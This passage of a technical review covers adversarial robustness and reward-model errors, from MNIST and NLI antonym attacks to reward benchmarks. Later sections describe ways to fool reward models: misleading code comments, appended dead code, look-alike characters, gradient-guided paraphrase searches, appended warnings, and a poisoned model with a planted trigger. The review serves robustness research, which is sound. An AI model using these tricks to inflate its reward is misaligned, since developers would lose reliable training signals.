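They make this precise with an artificial task. The true label z is +1 or −1. The first feature is x₁ = z/2, and the oracle's label is the sign of x₁. The second feature, x₂, equals z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2 and −z otherwise. Many other features are noisy and only weakly related to z. In the wider world k is large. At k = 100, x₂ matches the label 50.5% of the time, so it is almost useless. Dataset curation removes unusual inputs, and they represent this by lowering k to 1 + α for a small α. If α = 0.1, x₂ matches the oracle's label about 95% of the time.

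A classifier that outputs the sign of x₂ keeps its accuracy of about 95% even when every feature is changed by up to 0.99, because x₂ is always +1 or −1 and a change that small cannot flip its sign. But a change of just over 0.5 to x₁ reverses the oracle's label. An adversary can therefore make the classifier disagree with the oracle every time without changing the classifier's output. A standard classifier that uses all the features has the opposite weakness, because tiny changes to the many noisy features add up and flip its answer.

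If developers know that a feature is irrelevant, they can randomise it in the training data so the classifier cannot rely on it. Tramèr and colleagues tried a version of this on MNIST by rotating and shifting the digits during adversarial training. The classifiers agreed with people more often, and high robustness at large radii became harder to achieve, as it should when the perturbed images no longer match their labels. Classifiers trained at large radii still did worse than an undefended network. Augmentation helps only with the invariances developers specify, so rotating digits does not teach a classifier which added strokes matter.

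A more direct remedy is to train on the altered digits, but the result depends heavily on how they are labelled. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, generated 500 images with the automated algorithm and labelled them with either the starting image's label or the most common answer from ten people. They tested on the hand-made digits from the earlier study. Adversarial training alone had reduced a network's agreement with people from 80% to 57.9%. Further training on the 500 images reduced it to 28.0% with the starting images' labels, but raised it to 67.0% with the human labels.

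The human labels did not remove the trade-off. They improved agreement on the altered digits, but accuracy under sensitivity attacks fell from 88.9% to 52.1%. Training an ordinary network on both kinds of example at once worked better, with 71% agreement on the altered digits and 79% accuracy under sensitivity attacks. (In another run, an ordinary network trained with copied labels fell to 7.9% on normal digits. That is below chance, and wrong labels on some of 500 images don't easily explain it, so the run says little about copied labels in particular.)

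### The objection that MNIST is a toy case

MNIST is an easy target for this attack. Few people would call an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4 imperceptible, and research on colour photographs typically uses 8/255, or about 0.03. One could conclude that the researchers showed only that the radius they chose was unreasonable.

Tramèr and colleagues reply that MNIST was the only vision dataset on which anyone had trained models to withstand perturbations of a meaningful size. They expected the conflict to appear elsewhere as defences improved. To show that ℓ2 distance is misaligned in photographs too, they replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple and found that random noise of the same ℓ2 length was barely visible. This is good evidence of misalignment, but it does not show that any existing photograph classifier had become too invariant.

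Later work on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, partly supports the prediction. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) found in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* that some perturbations at 16/255 change what an image appears to show and others do not. Standard adversarial training assigns the old label in both cases. For one common method, raising the training radius from 8/255 to 16/255 cut accuracy on unaltered images from 81% to 65%. The group instead let predictions shift on images that had probably changed, which kept accuracy at 80% and slightly improved robustness at 8/255. They used the model's own predictions in place of the oracle, so the result does not establish how often people's labels changed. In the examples they inspected, low-contrast images changed appearance at smaller radii than high-contrast ones, which is another reason to doubt that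 one radius suits every input.

Addepalli and colleagues still regarded changes of 8/255 as imperceptible. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found that changes of that size can also alter which label fits an image. They showed three people and GPT-4 the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled their most robust classifier. By their criteria, 727 no longer fitted their original label. For 39% of those 727, the classifier and most of the people gave the same new label, so the classifier had followed a change that people also saw. Benchmarks still count these cases as sensitivity errors, but training the classifier to resist them would create invariance errors. All three people were members of the research team, so a larger study is needed to establish the exact count.

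Robustness training does not increase every kind of invariance. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of images that a network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence. CIFAR-10 images consist of 3,072 numbers, and for an undefended network the set had an effective dimension of about 3,060, so it extended in almost every direction. For the most robust networks the dimension was about 250, compared with about 10 for natural images of a class. A few samples from the robust networks' sets looked like the right animal, while samples from the undefended network's set looked like noise. This fits the finding that adversarial training makes metamers easier to recognise. Robustness training can remove much of a network's tolerance for noise far from any real image while adding tolerance for meaningful changes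 close to a real image.

### Synonyms and antonyms

Text allows a more direct test, because changing a word can change the meaning without any search through pixels. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) looked for the same trade-off in the language models BERT and RoBERTa. They used two tasks: MNLI, in which the model judges whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither, and QQP, in which it judges whether two questions are duplicates.

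Attacks meant to preserve the label could replace any number of words with near neighbours from a table of word embeddings. Attacks meant to change the label replaced a single word with an antonym from the dictionary WordNet. When "difference" was replaced with "sameness" in "What's the difference between analog and digital system?", BERT still labelled the question a duplicate of the one it was paired with. The attacks covered only MNLI pairs labelled as implication or contradiction and QQP pairs labelled as duplicates, because an antonym is unlikely to change the other labels.

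They then trained models with SAFER, which randomly swaps words for synonyms throughout training. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on MNLI, so lower is better. A2T is a more conventional form of adversarial training against word substitutions.

| Training | BERT, synonyms | BERT, antonyms | RoBERTa, synonyms | RoBERTa, antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37% | 57% | 31% | 56% |
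| A2T | 22% | 57% | 20% | 57% |
| SAFER | 11% | 63% | 10% | 67% |
| Contrastive (triplet) | 26% | 34% | 28% | 33% |

SAFER made the models much less prone to errors on synonym substitutions but somewhat more prone to errors on antonym substitutions, and the pattern was similar on QQP. A2T gave less protection against synonym attacks and had no consistent effect on antonym attacks, whose success rate on QQP fell from 45% to 36% for BERT and rose from 41% to 42% for RoBERTa. So not every method that reduces sensitivity errors causes this trade-off. Chen and colleagues also tested the effect of adding or removing a negation, such as changing "I can do it" to "I can't do it". SAFER made the models more vulnerable to these edits on QQP but had no significant effect on MNLI.

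Their remedy, Balanced Adversarial Training, adds a contrastive loss, which acts on distances between embeddings. For a text x, a synonym version s and an antonym version a, the triplet form is

max(0, d(x, s) + m − d(x, a)),

where d is a distance based on cosine similarity and m is a margin. The loss is zero once the antonym version is further from the original than the synonym version by at least m. Training thus pulls s towards x and pushes a away, which corrects the misalignment for these particular edits. The success rate of antonym attacks on BERT fell from 57% to 34%, and accuracy on unaltered text did not suffer. Synonym attacks succeeded less often than after ordinary training but more than twice as often as after SAFER.

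Chen and colleagues assumed that substituting an antonym changes the correct label, but did not check this with people. They acknowledge that the assumption can fail, because "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" still implies that we should do something outdoors when "great" becomes "bad". A model that keeps its answer in this case is right, but the test counts its answer as an error. The contrastive training used the same kind of antonym substitution as the test, so some of the improvement may come from learning to react to antonyms whether or not they affect the answer.

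## Why can a reward model not separate responses that its embedding merges?

The contrastive loss of Chen and colleagues reduced antonym errors by moving embeddings apart. Training only the head of a reward model can't always correct such errors. The head g computes the reward from the embedding alone, r(x, y) = g(φ(x, y)), so two responses with the same embedding get the same reward. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred, regardless of which one people prefer.

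Suppose an embedding merges a reply that recommends methotrexate once a week with one that recommends it once a day. The reward model then gives both replies the same reward, and so the same chance of being preferred to any third reply. If informed people rank a vague but harmless reply between the two, the model cannot match both preferences, because the vague reply's reward would have to be both lower and higher than the same number. Only a different embedding would fix this, not a larger head or more comparisons.

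Nikolaou and colleagues proved that exact merging is rare in standard language models. They also searched for it where it seemed most likely. They took the ten prompts with the closest embeddings, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared over 343 billion pairs per model without finding a collision. In most reward models, then, merged responses are only very close together, and a steep enough head could still separate them. The two closest texts in their Llama-3.1-8B test had embeddings 0.62 apart. A linear head would need a weight vector at least 1.6 long to give them rewards that differ by 1. A vector of that length would have to point along the difference between the two embeddings and still rank all other responses sensibly.

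### Information that the head does not use

A reward model can also give the same reward to two responses whose embeddings clearly differ, because the head reduces thousands of numbers to one. For a linear head, the embeddings that share a reward form a hyperplane, which has one dimension fewer than the whole space. A nonlinear head has a surface of the same dimension near any point where the head is smooth and its gradient is not zero. In a 4,096-dimensional embedding space, that surface has 4,095 dimensions. Extra layers can bend it, but they can't reduce its dimension while the output is a single number.

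An invariance error can arise because the embedding lacks the relevant information or because the head does not use it. A new head may fix the second problem but not the first. Researchers can investigate the cause by training a probe (a small, usually linear classifier) on frozen embeddings to predict a property of the text, such as whether a reply says "week" or "day". If a linear probe works on new texts, the embedding contains the information in a form that a linear head could use.

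Probe accuracy needs a baseline. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning agents, compares a probe with always guessing the most frequent answer, and reports the share of the possible improvement that the probe achieves. If 80% of replies say "week", always guessing "week" is 80% accurate, so a probe with 90% accuracy achieves half of the possible improvement. The study also uses a control task to check that the probe's success is not an artefact of training the probe.

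A probe can succeed even if the head does not use the information. To test whether the agent uses it, the same study edits the agent's activations along the direction that the probe found, checks whether the agent's action changes, and compares the result with a random edit of equal length. For a linear reward head, a calculation is enough, because moving an embedding a distance t along a unit direction v changes the reward by t(w · v), where w is the head's weight vector. If v predicts the dosage and w · v is close to zero, the head is not using that direction. Probably no real reply has the moved embedding, so it is worth also changing the word in a real reply and comparing the two rewards.

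A failed probe is harder to interpret. According to *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), the information may be absent or merely not linearly accessible. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that it cannot be absent, since the last-token vector identifies the whole text. Their argument holds for exact vectors, but in practice a developer can use only the information that a head can learn to extract from a limited number of comparisons.

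Some evidence suggests that the embeddings of actual reward models contain unused information. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, froze the embeddings of a reward model built on Gemma-2B. They took the differences between chosen and rejected embeddings in a dataset of 550,000 preference pairs and computed the perpendicular directions along which these differences vary most. Each direction can serve as a linear head. On comparisons about user-friendliness, an ordinary head trained on the same frozen embeddings was right 50.6% of the time, while the best of the first 100 directions was right 79.8%. For humour, the figures were 69.0% and 96.4%.

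These gains are optimistic, because Luo and colleagues picked the best direction for each quality on the test data, and some qualities had fewer than 100 comparisons. But if 100 heads guessed at random on that many comparisons, the best would score only about 65%, so luck doesn't explain the whole difference. The ordinary head's low weight on user-friendliness may not be a mistake. Its single direction has to fit all the preferences in the training data, and the people who gave them may have cared more about other things.

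### Embedding loss and agreement cost

Even an embedding that merges nothing can leave a reward model unable to match people's preferences. Dong and colleagues show this by splitting the model's loss into two parts. For a pair of responses, let p be the pooled probability that people prefer the first one. Let q be the average of p over all pairs with the same two embeddings, which is the best prediction anyone could make from the embeddings alone. Let s be the reward model's own probability, σ(r(first) − r(second)). The excess loss is the difference between the model's cross-entropy and that of an ideal model that knows every p. It equals

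average of D(p‖q) + average of D(q‖s),

where D(a‖b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures how badly b predicts an event with probability a. The first average is the embedding loss, the cost of merging responses that people treat differently. The second is the agreement cost, which arises when no set of single scores reproduces q. The split is exact because q and s are the same for all pairs that share embeddings, so the deviations of p from q cancel out.

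To see where agreement cost comes from, take three annotators who rank responses A, B and C. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each is perfectly consistent, yet two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is a Condorcet cycle. To match these probabilities, each of the three reward differences would have to be log 2, or 0.69, for a total of 2.08. But the total is always zero:

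(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0.

Dong and colleagues use these same probabilities in an example where A has the features (1, 0), B has (0, 1) and C has (1, 1). An embedding that keeps only the first feature merges A and C, so the model must give each a probability of one half against the other, although two thirds of people prefer C. B loses to A and beats C by the same margin, so q for B against the merged pair is also one half. Equal rewards fit q perfectly, and the whole excess loss is embedding loss. If the embedding keeps both features, the embedding loss disappears, but the head's rewards cannot fit the cycle. Equal rewards for all three responses are again the best fit, and the whole excess loss is agreement cost. If we draw both responses independently at random from the three, the excess loss is 0.038 per comparison with either embedding (using natural logarithms).

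So the richer embedding didn't help, but it did no harm either. More generally, a richer embedding cannot raise the lowest achievable loss, because a head on it can reproduce any reward that was possible on the poorer one by giving the new feature no weight. In practice, a richer embedding can still do worse, because developers fit the head to a limited number of comparisons and each new feature adds a weight to estimate. If people's disagreement about the newly separated responses is cyclic, the extra detail may not improve the fit enough to offset the added estimation error.

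The paper's main theorem bounds the excess loss from below by twice the mean squared gap between p and q, plus a term that grows with the frequency and strength of cycles among three random responses. As the embedding gains detail, the squared gap stays the same or falls, while a lower limit on the cycle term stays the same or rises. This trade-off is between bounds, and the loss itself need not follow it. In the three-response example, adding a second feature to the embedding lowers the bound from 0.037 to 0.012, but the lowest achievable loss stays at 0.038.

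The result needs several conditions:

- Each richer embedding must keep every distinction that the poorer one made. Adding coordinates satisfies this, but switching to a different language model may not.
- Annotators must disagree in cycles with clear margins, or the guaranteed part of the cycle term vanishes.
- The reward model's probabilities must lie no further from 50% than q does.

The last condition can exclude the best reward, although Dong and colleagues call it mild. If people are evenly split between A and B and between B and C, but 90% prefer A to C, the condition requires A, B and C to have equal rewards, even though giving A a higher reward than C would fit these preferences better.

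The error from merging also depends on how differently people value the merged responses. Suppose a person's utility changes by at most L times the distance between two texts, and the embedding merges only texts within a distance ε of each other. The mean squared gap between p and q is then at most L²ε²/4. If we measure distance by the number of words edited, a single edit in the methotrexate example makes a safe reply dangerous, so L must be very large and the bound guarantees little.

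Dong and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic data and on three real datasets: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgements of chatbot dialogues). They embedded the real items with general-purpose sentence encoders, not reward models, and fitted one score to each group of items that shared an embedding. As the number of dimensions grew, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. With nested embeddings and perfectly fitted scores, the total could not have risen as dimensions were added, so the rise probably reflects imperfect fitting. The rise in agreement cost is better evidence that single scores fit real preferences poorly, although chance can also create apparent cycles where only a few people judged each pair.

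### Preference and nuisance directions

A more common problem than merging is that the differences people care about are small compared with those they do not. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, studied this in text embeddings for online deliberation, where participants write opinions and vote on each other's statements. They assume that, for any topic, a few directions in the embedding carry a text's stance and values, and they treat the rest, which carry wording and style, as nuisance.

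The task is to use a text that a participant wrote, the anchor, to predict which of two statements the participant prefers. A simple method picks the statement with the higher cosine similarity to the anchor. For vectors of length one, cosine similarity is a sum of products, so the difference between the two statements' similarities splits exactly into a stance part and a nuisance part with equal weight. People who agree often use similar words, so the nuisance part can produce the correct prediction because of wording rather than stance.

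To separate opinion from wording, Blair and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite participants' texts in two ways. One version kept the opinion and changed the wording, and the other kept most of the wording and reversed the opinion. One original text argued that something should be legal and that religion has no place in politics. Changing "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place" produced a text with a similarity of 0.87 to the original, while a rewording that kept the opinion scored only 0.82.

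They built 875 of these hard triplets and tested four widely used encoders. They then trained each encoder on similar synthetic triplets, a method they call decorrelated preference tuning. The table shows how often each encoder placed the right statement closer to the anchor. The natural triplets come from participants' votes and ratings in 11 datasets.

| Encoder | Natural, before | Natural, after | Hard, before | Hard, after |
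|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 68.6% | 48.3% | 80.0% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 63.0% | 26.7% | 78.7% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 61.1% | 6.3% | 32.8% |
| all-mpnet-base | 57.8% | 58.6% | 8.2% | 27.4% |

Before tuning, BGE-large and all-mpnet-base placed the statement with the opposite opinion closer more than 90% of the time. After tuning, they were still wrong on most hard triplets.

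A short theorem shows why the tuning should help. It assigns the nuisance part a weight λ, which equals 1 in ordinary cosine similarity. If the nuisance part favours the wrong statement on average once the stance parts are fixed, any weight in the range 0 ≤ λ < 1 gives a lower Bradley–Terry loss than λ = 1. The proof shows that the loss is convex in λ and increasing at λ = 0, so a slightly negative weight would lower the loss further, and the encoder would then favour statements just for using different words. Blair and colleagues therefore stopped training early, after only 46 steps on 750 triplets for sentence-T5-XL.

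GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test triplets, so some of the improvement on hard triplets could reflect its writing habits. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the training triplets instead, sentence-T5-XL still reached 80.3%, which suggests that this effect is small. The gains on natural triplets are smaller, but they reflect people's own choices. Mislabeling 10% of the training triplets by swapping their two statements lowered accuracy on hard triplets from 80.0% to 77.1%, and mislabeling 30% lowered it to 64.1%.

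The untuned embeddings already contained much of the stance information. Blair and colleagues froze sentence-T5-XL and used participants' votes to learn one linear map per topic from the embedding to 20 numbers. Distances between the mapped texts gave the right answer for 77.6% of natural triplets and 81.1% of hard ones, although the training data contained no hard triplets.

A reward head is more like this map than like cosine similarity, because it too can learn which directions matter. The failure rates in the table therefore do not apply to reward models, though they strengthen the case against using raw distance between embeddings to decide that two responses are interchangeable. The distinction between preference and nuisance directions does apply to reward models. A linear head is prone to sensitivity errors if it gives weight to nuisance directions, and to invariance errors if it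 gives too little weight to a preference direction.

### How training spreads reward

Which directions the head uses depends on how training changes its weights. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked this out for explicit reward models, the kind with a head on an embedding. Their derivation assumes that the embeddings stay fixed and only a linear head learns. Let h⁺ and h⁻ be the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses in a training pair. One step of gradient descent adds ηg(h⁺ − h⁻) to the weight vector, where η is the learning rate and g is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong choice. The reward of any other response, with embedding h, then changes by

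ηg · h · (h⁺ − h⁻).

The words of that other response affect its reward only through h. The reward rises if h is more closely aligned with the chosen response's embedding than with the rejected one's, even if the other response shares no words with either.

Giving similar responses similar embeddings helps a reward model generalise. In one experiment, Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing, then tested them on paraphrases. Explicit reward models ranked every paraphrased pair correctly. Implicit reward models, which compute the reward from the probability that a language model assigns to the response, ranked only about 2% correctly, although they had ranked every pair correctly in the original wording.

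In a more realistic test, the researchers trained all the weights on a general chat dataset and used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase or translate the test responses. Explicit models were right 66.5% of the time and implicit ones 60.2%. On separate math and code test sets, which the paper classes as a change of domain, the implicit models did better, at 72.0% against 62.1%. Relying on the embedding therefore helps with reworded responses but not with every kind of new response.

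The same formula spreads mistakes, although Razin and colleagues did not measure this. If an annotator mislabels a pair, the training step raises the reward of responses whose embeddings are similar to that of the response that should have lost. Even a correct label can have this effect. If the weekly methotrexate reply is preferred to an unhelpful refusal, the step that raises its reward also raises the reward of the daily version, by almost as much when their embeddings are close. A reward model can also learn to reward unintended cues in this way. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

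The head can learn the difference between the weekly and daily replies only from training pairs that compare them. For such a pair, each step widens the reward gap by ηg|h⁺ − h⁻|². If the two embeddings were ten times closer together, each step would widen the gap by only a hundredth as much. A head can therefore fail to learn a distinction that its embedding contains because training ends before the reward gap has grown much. Developers often train the language model along with the head, which can move the embeddings apart and adds terms to the formula that depend on the network's architecture.

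## How often do trained reward models make each error?

Close embeddings and badly learned weights can cause a reward model to make errors, but how often this happens has to be measured. Researchers edit a prompt or a response and compare the scores before and after. They also need a judgment of whether the edit should have mattered. In the published tests, this judgment mostly comes from a template, a benchmark's labels or another language model, and rarely from people who have read both versions, so the error rates are only as reliable as these substitutes for the oracle.

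### Edits that should leave the ranking alone

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of sensitivity errors. It starts from RewardBench, a benchmark in which each prompt has a better and a worse response, and applies 28 kinds of edit that should not change which response is better. It tests ten models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Seven score each response, and the other three are language models that read both responses and pick one. Many of the edits alter both responses in the same way. For example, putting quotation marks around both responses may make each one worse, but it should not change their ranking.

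The table shows how often three of the models ranked the better response first, before and after an edit. Guessing would give 50%.

| Edit | Skywork-Reward, 8B | InternLM2-Reward, 20B | Skywork-Critic, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks added | 91% → 92% | 92% → 91% | 95% → 95% |
| Typos from neighbouring keys | 91% → 87% | 88% → 82% | 92% → 90% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 92% → 82% |
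| Look-alike characters | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% | 92% → 59% |
| Answer formats swapped (maths) | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 97% → 83% |
| Misleading comments (code) | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 99% → 42% |
| Rival program appended (code) | 93% → 15% | 96% → 39% | 99% → 49% |

Look-alike characters are letters from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "е" in place of a Latin "e". They give the clearest evidence of sensitivity errors in the benchmark, because readers who can't see a difference have no reason to change their preference. The misleading comments mark each line of the correct program "# bad" and each line of the faulty one "# good". They made eight of the ten models score below chance, although they don't change how the programs run. In the last row, each program has the other's code added after its final return statement, where it never runs.

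The maths row reflects a flaw in RewardBench itself. Its correct maths solutions all give the final answer in a LaTeX box, while the incorrect ones all give it under an "# Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the Skywork scoring model's accuracy fell from 95% to 73%, so part of its original accuracy probably came from recognising the format.

A drop in accuracy gives only a lower bound on the number of errors. If an edit lowers accuracy from 91% to 75%, it must have turned at least 16% of all pairs from right to wrong, and more if it also corrected some pairs. Edits do correct some pairs, as when the accuracy of QRM-Llama3.1-8B rose from 71% to 83% after researchers appended empty phrases such as "and true is true".

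The paraphrase figures are less certain than the others. Llama-3-70B wrote the paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues made only small-scale manual checks. For some other edits, including translation into Spanish and back, they required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between the original and edited text. This threshold offers limited protection against changes in meaning, because *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* found that a sentence with its meaning reversed can be closer to the original than a faithful restatement is. If a paraphrase blurs the difference between two close responses, people's preference may change too, and the reward model's new ranking may be right.

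Robustness also varies between similar models. *Reward Auditor* (2025) scores each reward model's risk under each kind of edit and tests whether that risk is statistically significant. On safety prompts, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B showed no significant risk under any of ten edits, but its updated version, v0.2, showed significant risk under five. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B was stable under all five edits to the prompt but unstable under three of the five stylistic edits to the response.

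Sensitivity errors also occur in models that judge whether a robot has carried out an instruction. According to *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), two general-purpose models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Scout, switched between "success" and "failure" on more than half of all trajectories in one setting when only the wording of the instruction changed. Two models trained specifically to give rewards switched much less often. Some models gave consistent verdicts that were inaccurate.

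### Searching for a paraphrase that flips the choice

The edits in reWordBench are the same for every model, whereas *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a search for a paraphrase that flips one particular model's choice. The search starts from a pair that the model ranks correctly and uses gradients to find the tokens that most affect the rewards. GPT-4o then rewords the five most influential places in each response, with instructions to keep the meaning. These steps repeat until the ranking flips, up to 15 times.

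The researchers ran the search on Anthropic HH, a set of human comparisons of responses for harmlessness, and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The table gives each model's accuracy before the search and the share of its correct rankings that the search reversed. The makers of Poisoned-Reward-7B deliberately corrupted 10% of its training data for research on hidden triggers.

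| Reward model | HH, accuracy before | HH, reversed | TruthfulQA, accuracy before | TruthfulQA, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 62% | 41% | 28% | 63% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 4B | 64% | 38% | 28% | 64% |
| Beaver-7B | 53% | 53% | 14% | 60% |
| Poisoned-Reward-7B | 74% | 31% | 64% | 28% |

Models with low initial accuracy lost more of their correct rankings, perhaps because many of those rankings were close. Beaver-7B did barely better than guessing on HH, so some of its correct choices were probably luck. On TruthfulQA, three models mostly preferred the answer labelled as worse. Those labels came from an automatic similarity score, so labelling errors may partly explain the result.

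The flip rates also measure how often a deliberate search finds a paraphrase that flips the ranking, not how often an ordinary rewording would flip it. The search could favour paraphrases that don't quite preserve the meaning, since a real change in meaning can flip a ranking. In one published example, about a user who feels better when drunk, the opening of the better reply changed from "Sounds like alcohol is something you use to calm down" to "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to for unwinding". Someone judging harmlessness could reasonably object to the breezier tone. The paper reports no human check of the paraphrases.

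In another test, the researchers added to the better response a warning that it may be harmful, and added praise to the worse one. This reversed 27% to 76% of correct HH rankings. People might also change their minds here, because a warning gives them some reason to trust a response less.

The researchers also looked for traces of the flips inside the models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a hidden state as a combination of a few active features, here out of 16,384. They averaged the features over each response, took the difference between the two responses, and trained a classifier to tell flipped pairs from unaltered ones. On HH paraphrases the classifier was right 92% to 95% of the time, compared with 51% to 56% for one that used averaged hidden states. Some of this accuracy seems to come from recognising GPT-4o's style, because accuracy for one model fell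 from 94.6% to 72.5% when Claude wrote the paraphrases. Since the flipped pairs were compared with unaltered text, the features may also reflect rewording in general, even when it doesn't cause a flip.

Correcting for these features gives a better idea of whether they cause the flips. One version suppresses the 200 features that rose most after an edit, which restored the right ranking for 26% to 44% of the flipped HH paraphrases. But in a control on Poisoned-Reward-7B, suppressing 200 random features did almost as well (34.8% against 35.4%), so the chosen features don't explain the paraphrase flips in that model. They do explain its response to a planted trigger word, where suppressing them restored the right ranking in 95.1% of cases, against 14.1% for random features. A second version, which adds a learned correction to the reward, repaired 81% to 100% of the HH flips caused by appended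 warnings and praise, but only 21% to 65% of those caused by paraphrases.

### Equally good answers with unequal scores

Ranking accuracy leaves out cases where people see no difference between two responses. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers because the tournament includes singles and doubles. The reward model Skywork V1 gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, got −18.8. Replacing one correct answer with another therefore dropped the score below that of a wrong answer, which is a sensitivity error.

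To measure this, Viswanathan and colleagues split accuracy into two quantities. Let ε be the largest gap in reward that counts as a tie.

- Discriminative ability is the probability that r(a) > r(b) + ε, given that a is better than b.
- Specificity is the probability that |r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε, given that a and b are equally good.

Most benchmarks assume that one response is always better, so they measure only discriminative ability, with ε at zero. A model can score perfectly on that measure and still have very low specificity. Suppose that quality comes in whole steps, each step adds s to the reward, and noise shifts each reward by less than s/2 in either direction. A better response then always outscores a worse one. But if the noise is uniform over that range, the rewards of two equally good responses lie within εs of each other with probability ε(2 − ε), which is only 19% for ε = 0.1.

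The table shows results for four reward models on the "Ties" part of RewardBench 2, where a prompt can have several correct answers. For each prompt, ε is 10% of the spread of rewards. The last two columns show the effect of a remedy that groups responses with similar rewards and gives each group a single score. The remedy runs the reward model several times, with a few randomly chosen units switched off each time, and uses the variation in rewards to judge which ones are too close to separate.

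| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Discriminative ability, grouped | Specificity, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 42.4% | 97.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 45.2% | 96.0% | 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 41.4% | 82.6% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 35.4% | 85.4% | 56.0% |

All four models separated good answers from bad ones well but treated most equally good answers as different. Grouping helped, though it lowered GRM's discriminative ability by 14 points while greatly increasing its specificity. Much the same trade-off occurs in image classifiers when developers enlarge the radius of adversarial training.

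Viswanathan and colleagues assumed, without confirmation from a judge, that all correct answers to a prompt are equally good and all incorrect ones equally bad. The first assumption is plausible for factual questions. The second is weaker, because people may prefer a nearly correct answer to a ridiculous one, in which case a difference in their rewards is not an error.

Differences in reward between equally good responses matter in reinforcement learning because common algorithms reinforce any response that scores above its group's average. To test this, the researchers trained a reward model on pairs of responses. In 80% of the pairs, the responses differed in whether they followed instructions. In the other 20%, they differed only in wording, and the labels favoured the response with hedging words such as "possibly". A language model trained on this reward hedged excessively and became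 worse at following instructions. Grouping the rewards limited these effects.

### Corrupted arguments that keep their scores

Most evidence on invariance errors comes from mathematics, where it is easier to show that an edit has made a response wrong. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two process reward models, which score every step of a solution. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B estimates the chance of success at each step, so they used its score for the last step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is designed to find the first mistake, so they used its lowest step score.

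GPT-4o made eight kinds of edit and then checked that each had the intended effect. The table shows the average change in a score that runs from 0 to 1, with the standard deviation in brackets. The first four edits should not change the score.

| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Wordier steps | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Terser steps | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
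| Reordering within a step | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
| False assumption inserted | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |
| Solution paired with another question | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| Question removed | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |

Tiwari and colleagues found that rephrasing and changes of length moved the score by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases. This does not necessarily conflict with reWordBench, where paraphrases caused many errors, because the models Tiwari and colleagues tested learn to judge mathematical steps rather than general preferences, and the study measured changes in score rather than in ranking. A shift of 0.03 in one score can reverse the order of two solutions whose scores differ by 0.02.

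Many corrupted solutions kept high scores. For false assumptions, Qwen's score fell by 0.78 on average and Skywork's by only 0.15. Qwen's score often fell by a full point, but it also often barely changed. If every score had either fallen by a full point or stayed the same, Qwen's average would mean that about 22% of these solutions lost nothing.

It is unclear which model handles a mismatched question better. According to the paper's text, Skywork's score typically falls by about 0.8 while Qwen's stays high, but the paper's averages show a larger fall for Qwen. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that such models detect fluent reasoning rather than verify logic. That doesn't fit the result for changed numbers well, because Qwen's score drops by 0.85 even though the solution reads as fluently as before.

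The researchers also missed the most important cases in their manual checks, because they inspected an edit only if the score had moved by more than 0.5. When a corrupted solution's score hardly moved, only GPT-4o had confirmed the corruption. One of the paper's examples adds the words "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" to a step about remainders. The assumption is unwarranted, but it may not affect anything that follows, and a mathematics teacher might deduct little or nothing for it.

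### Solutions without their problem

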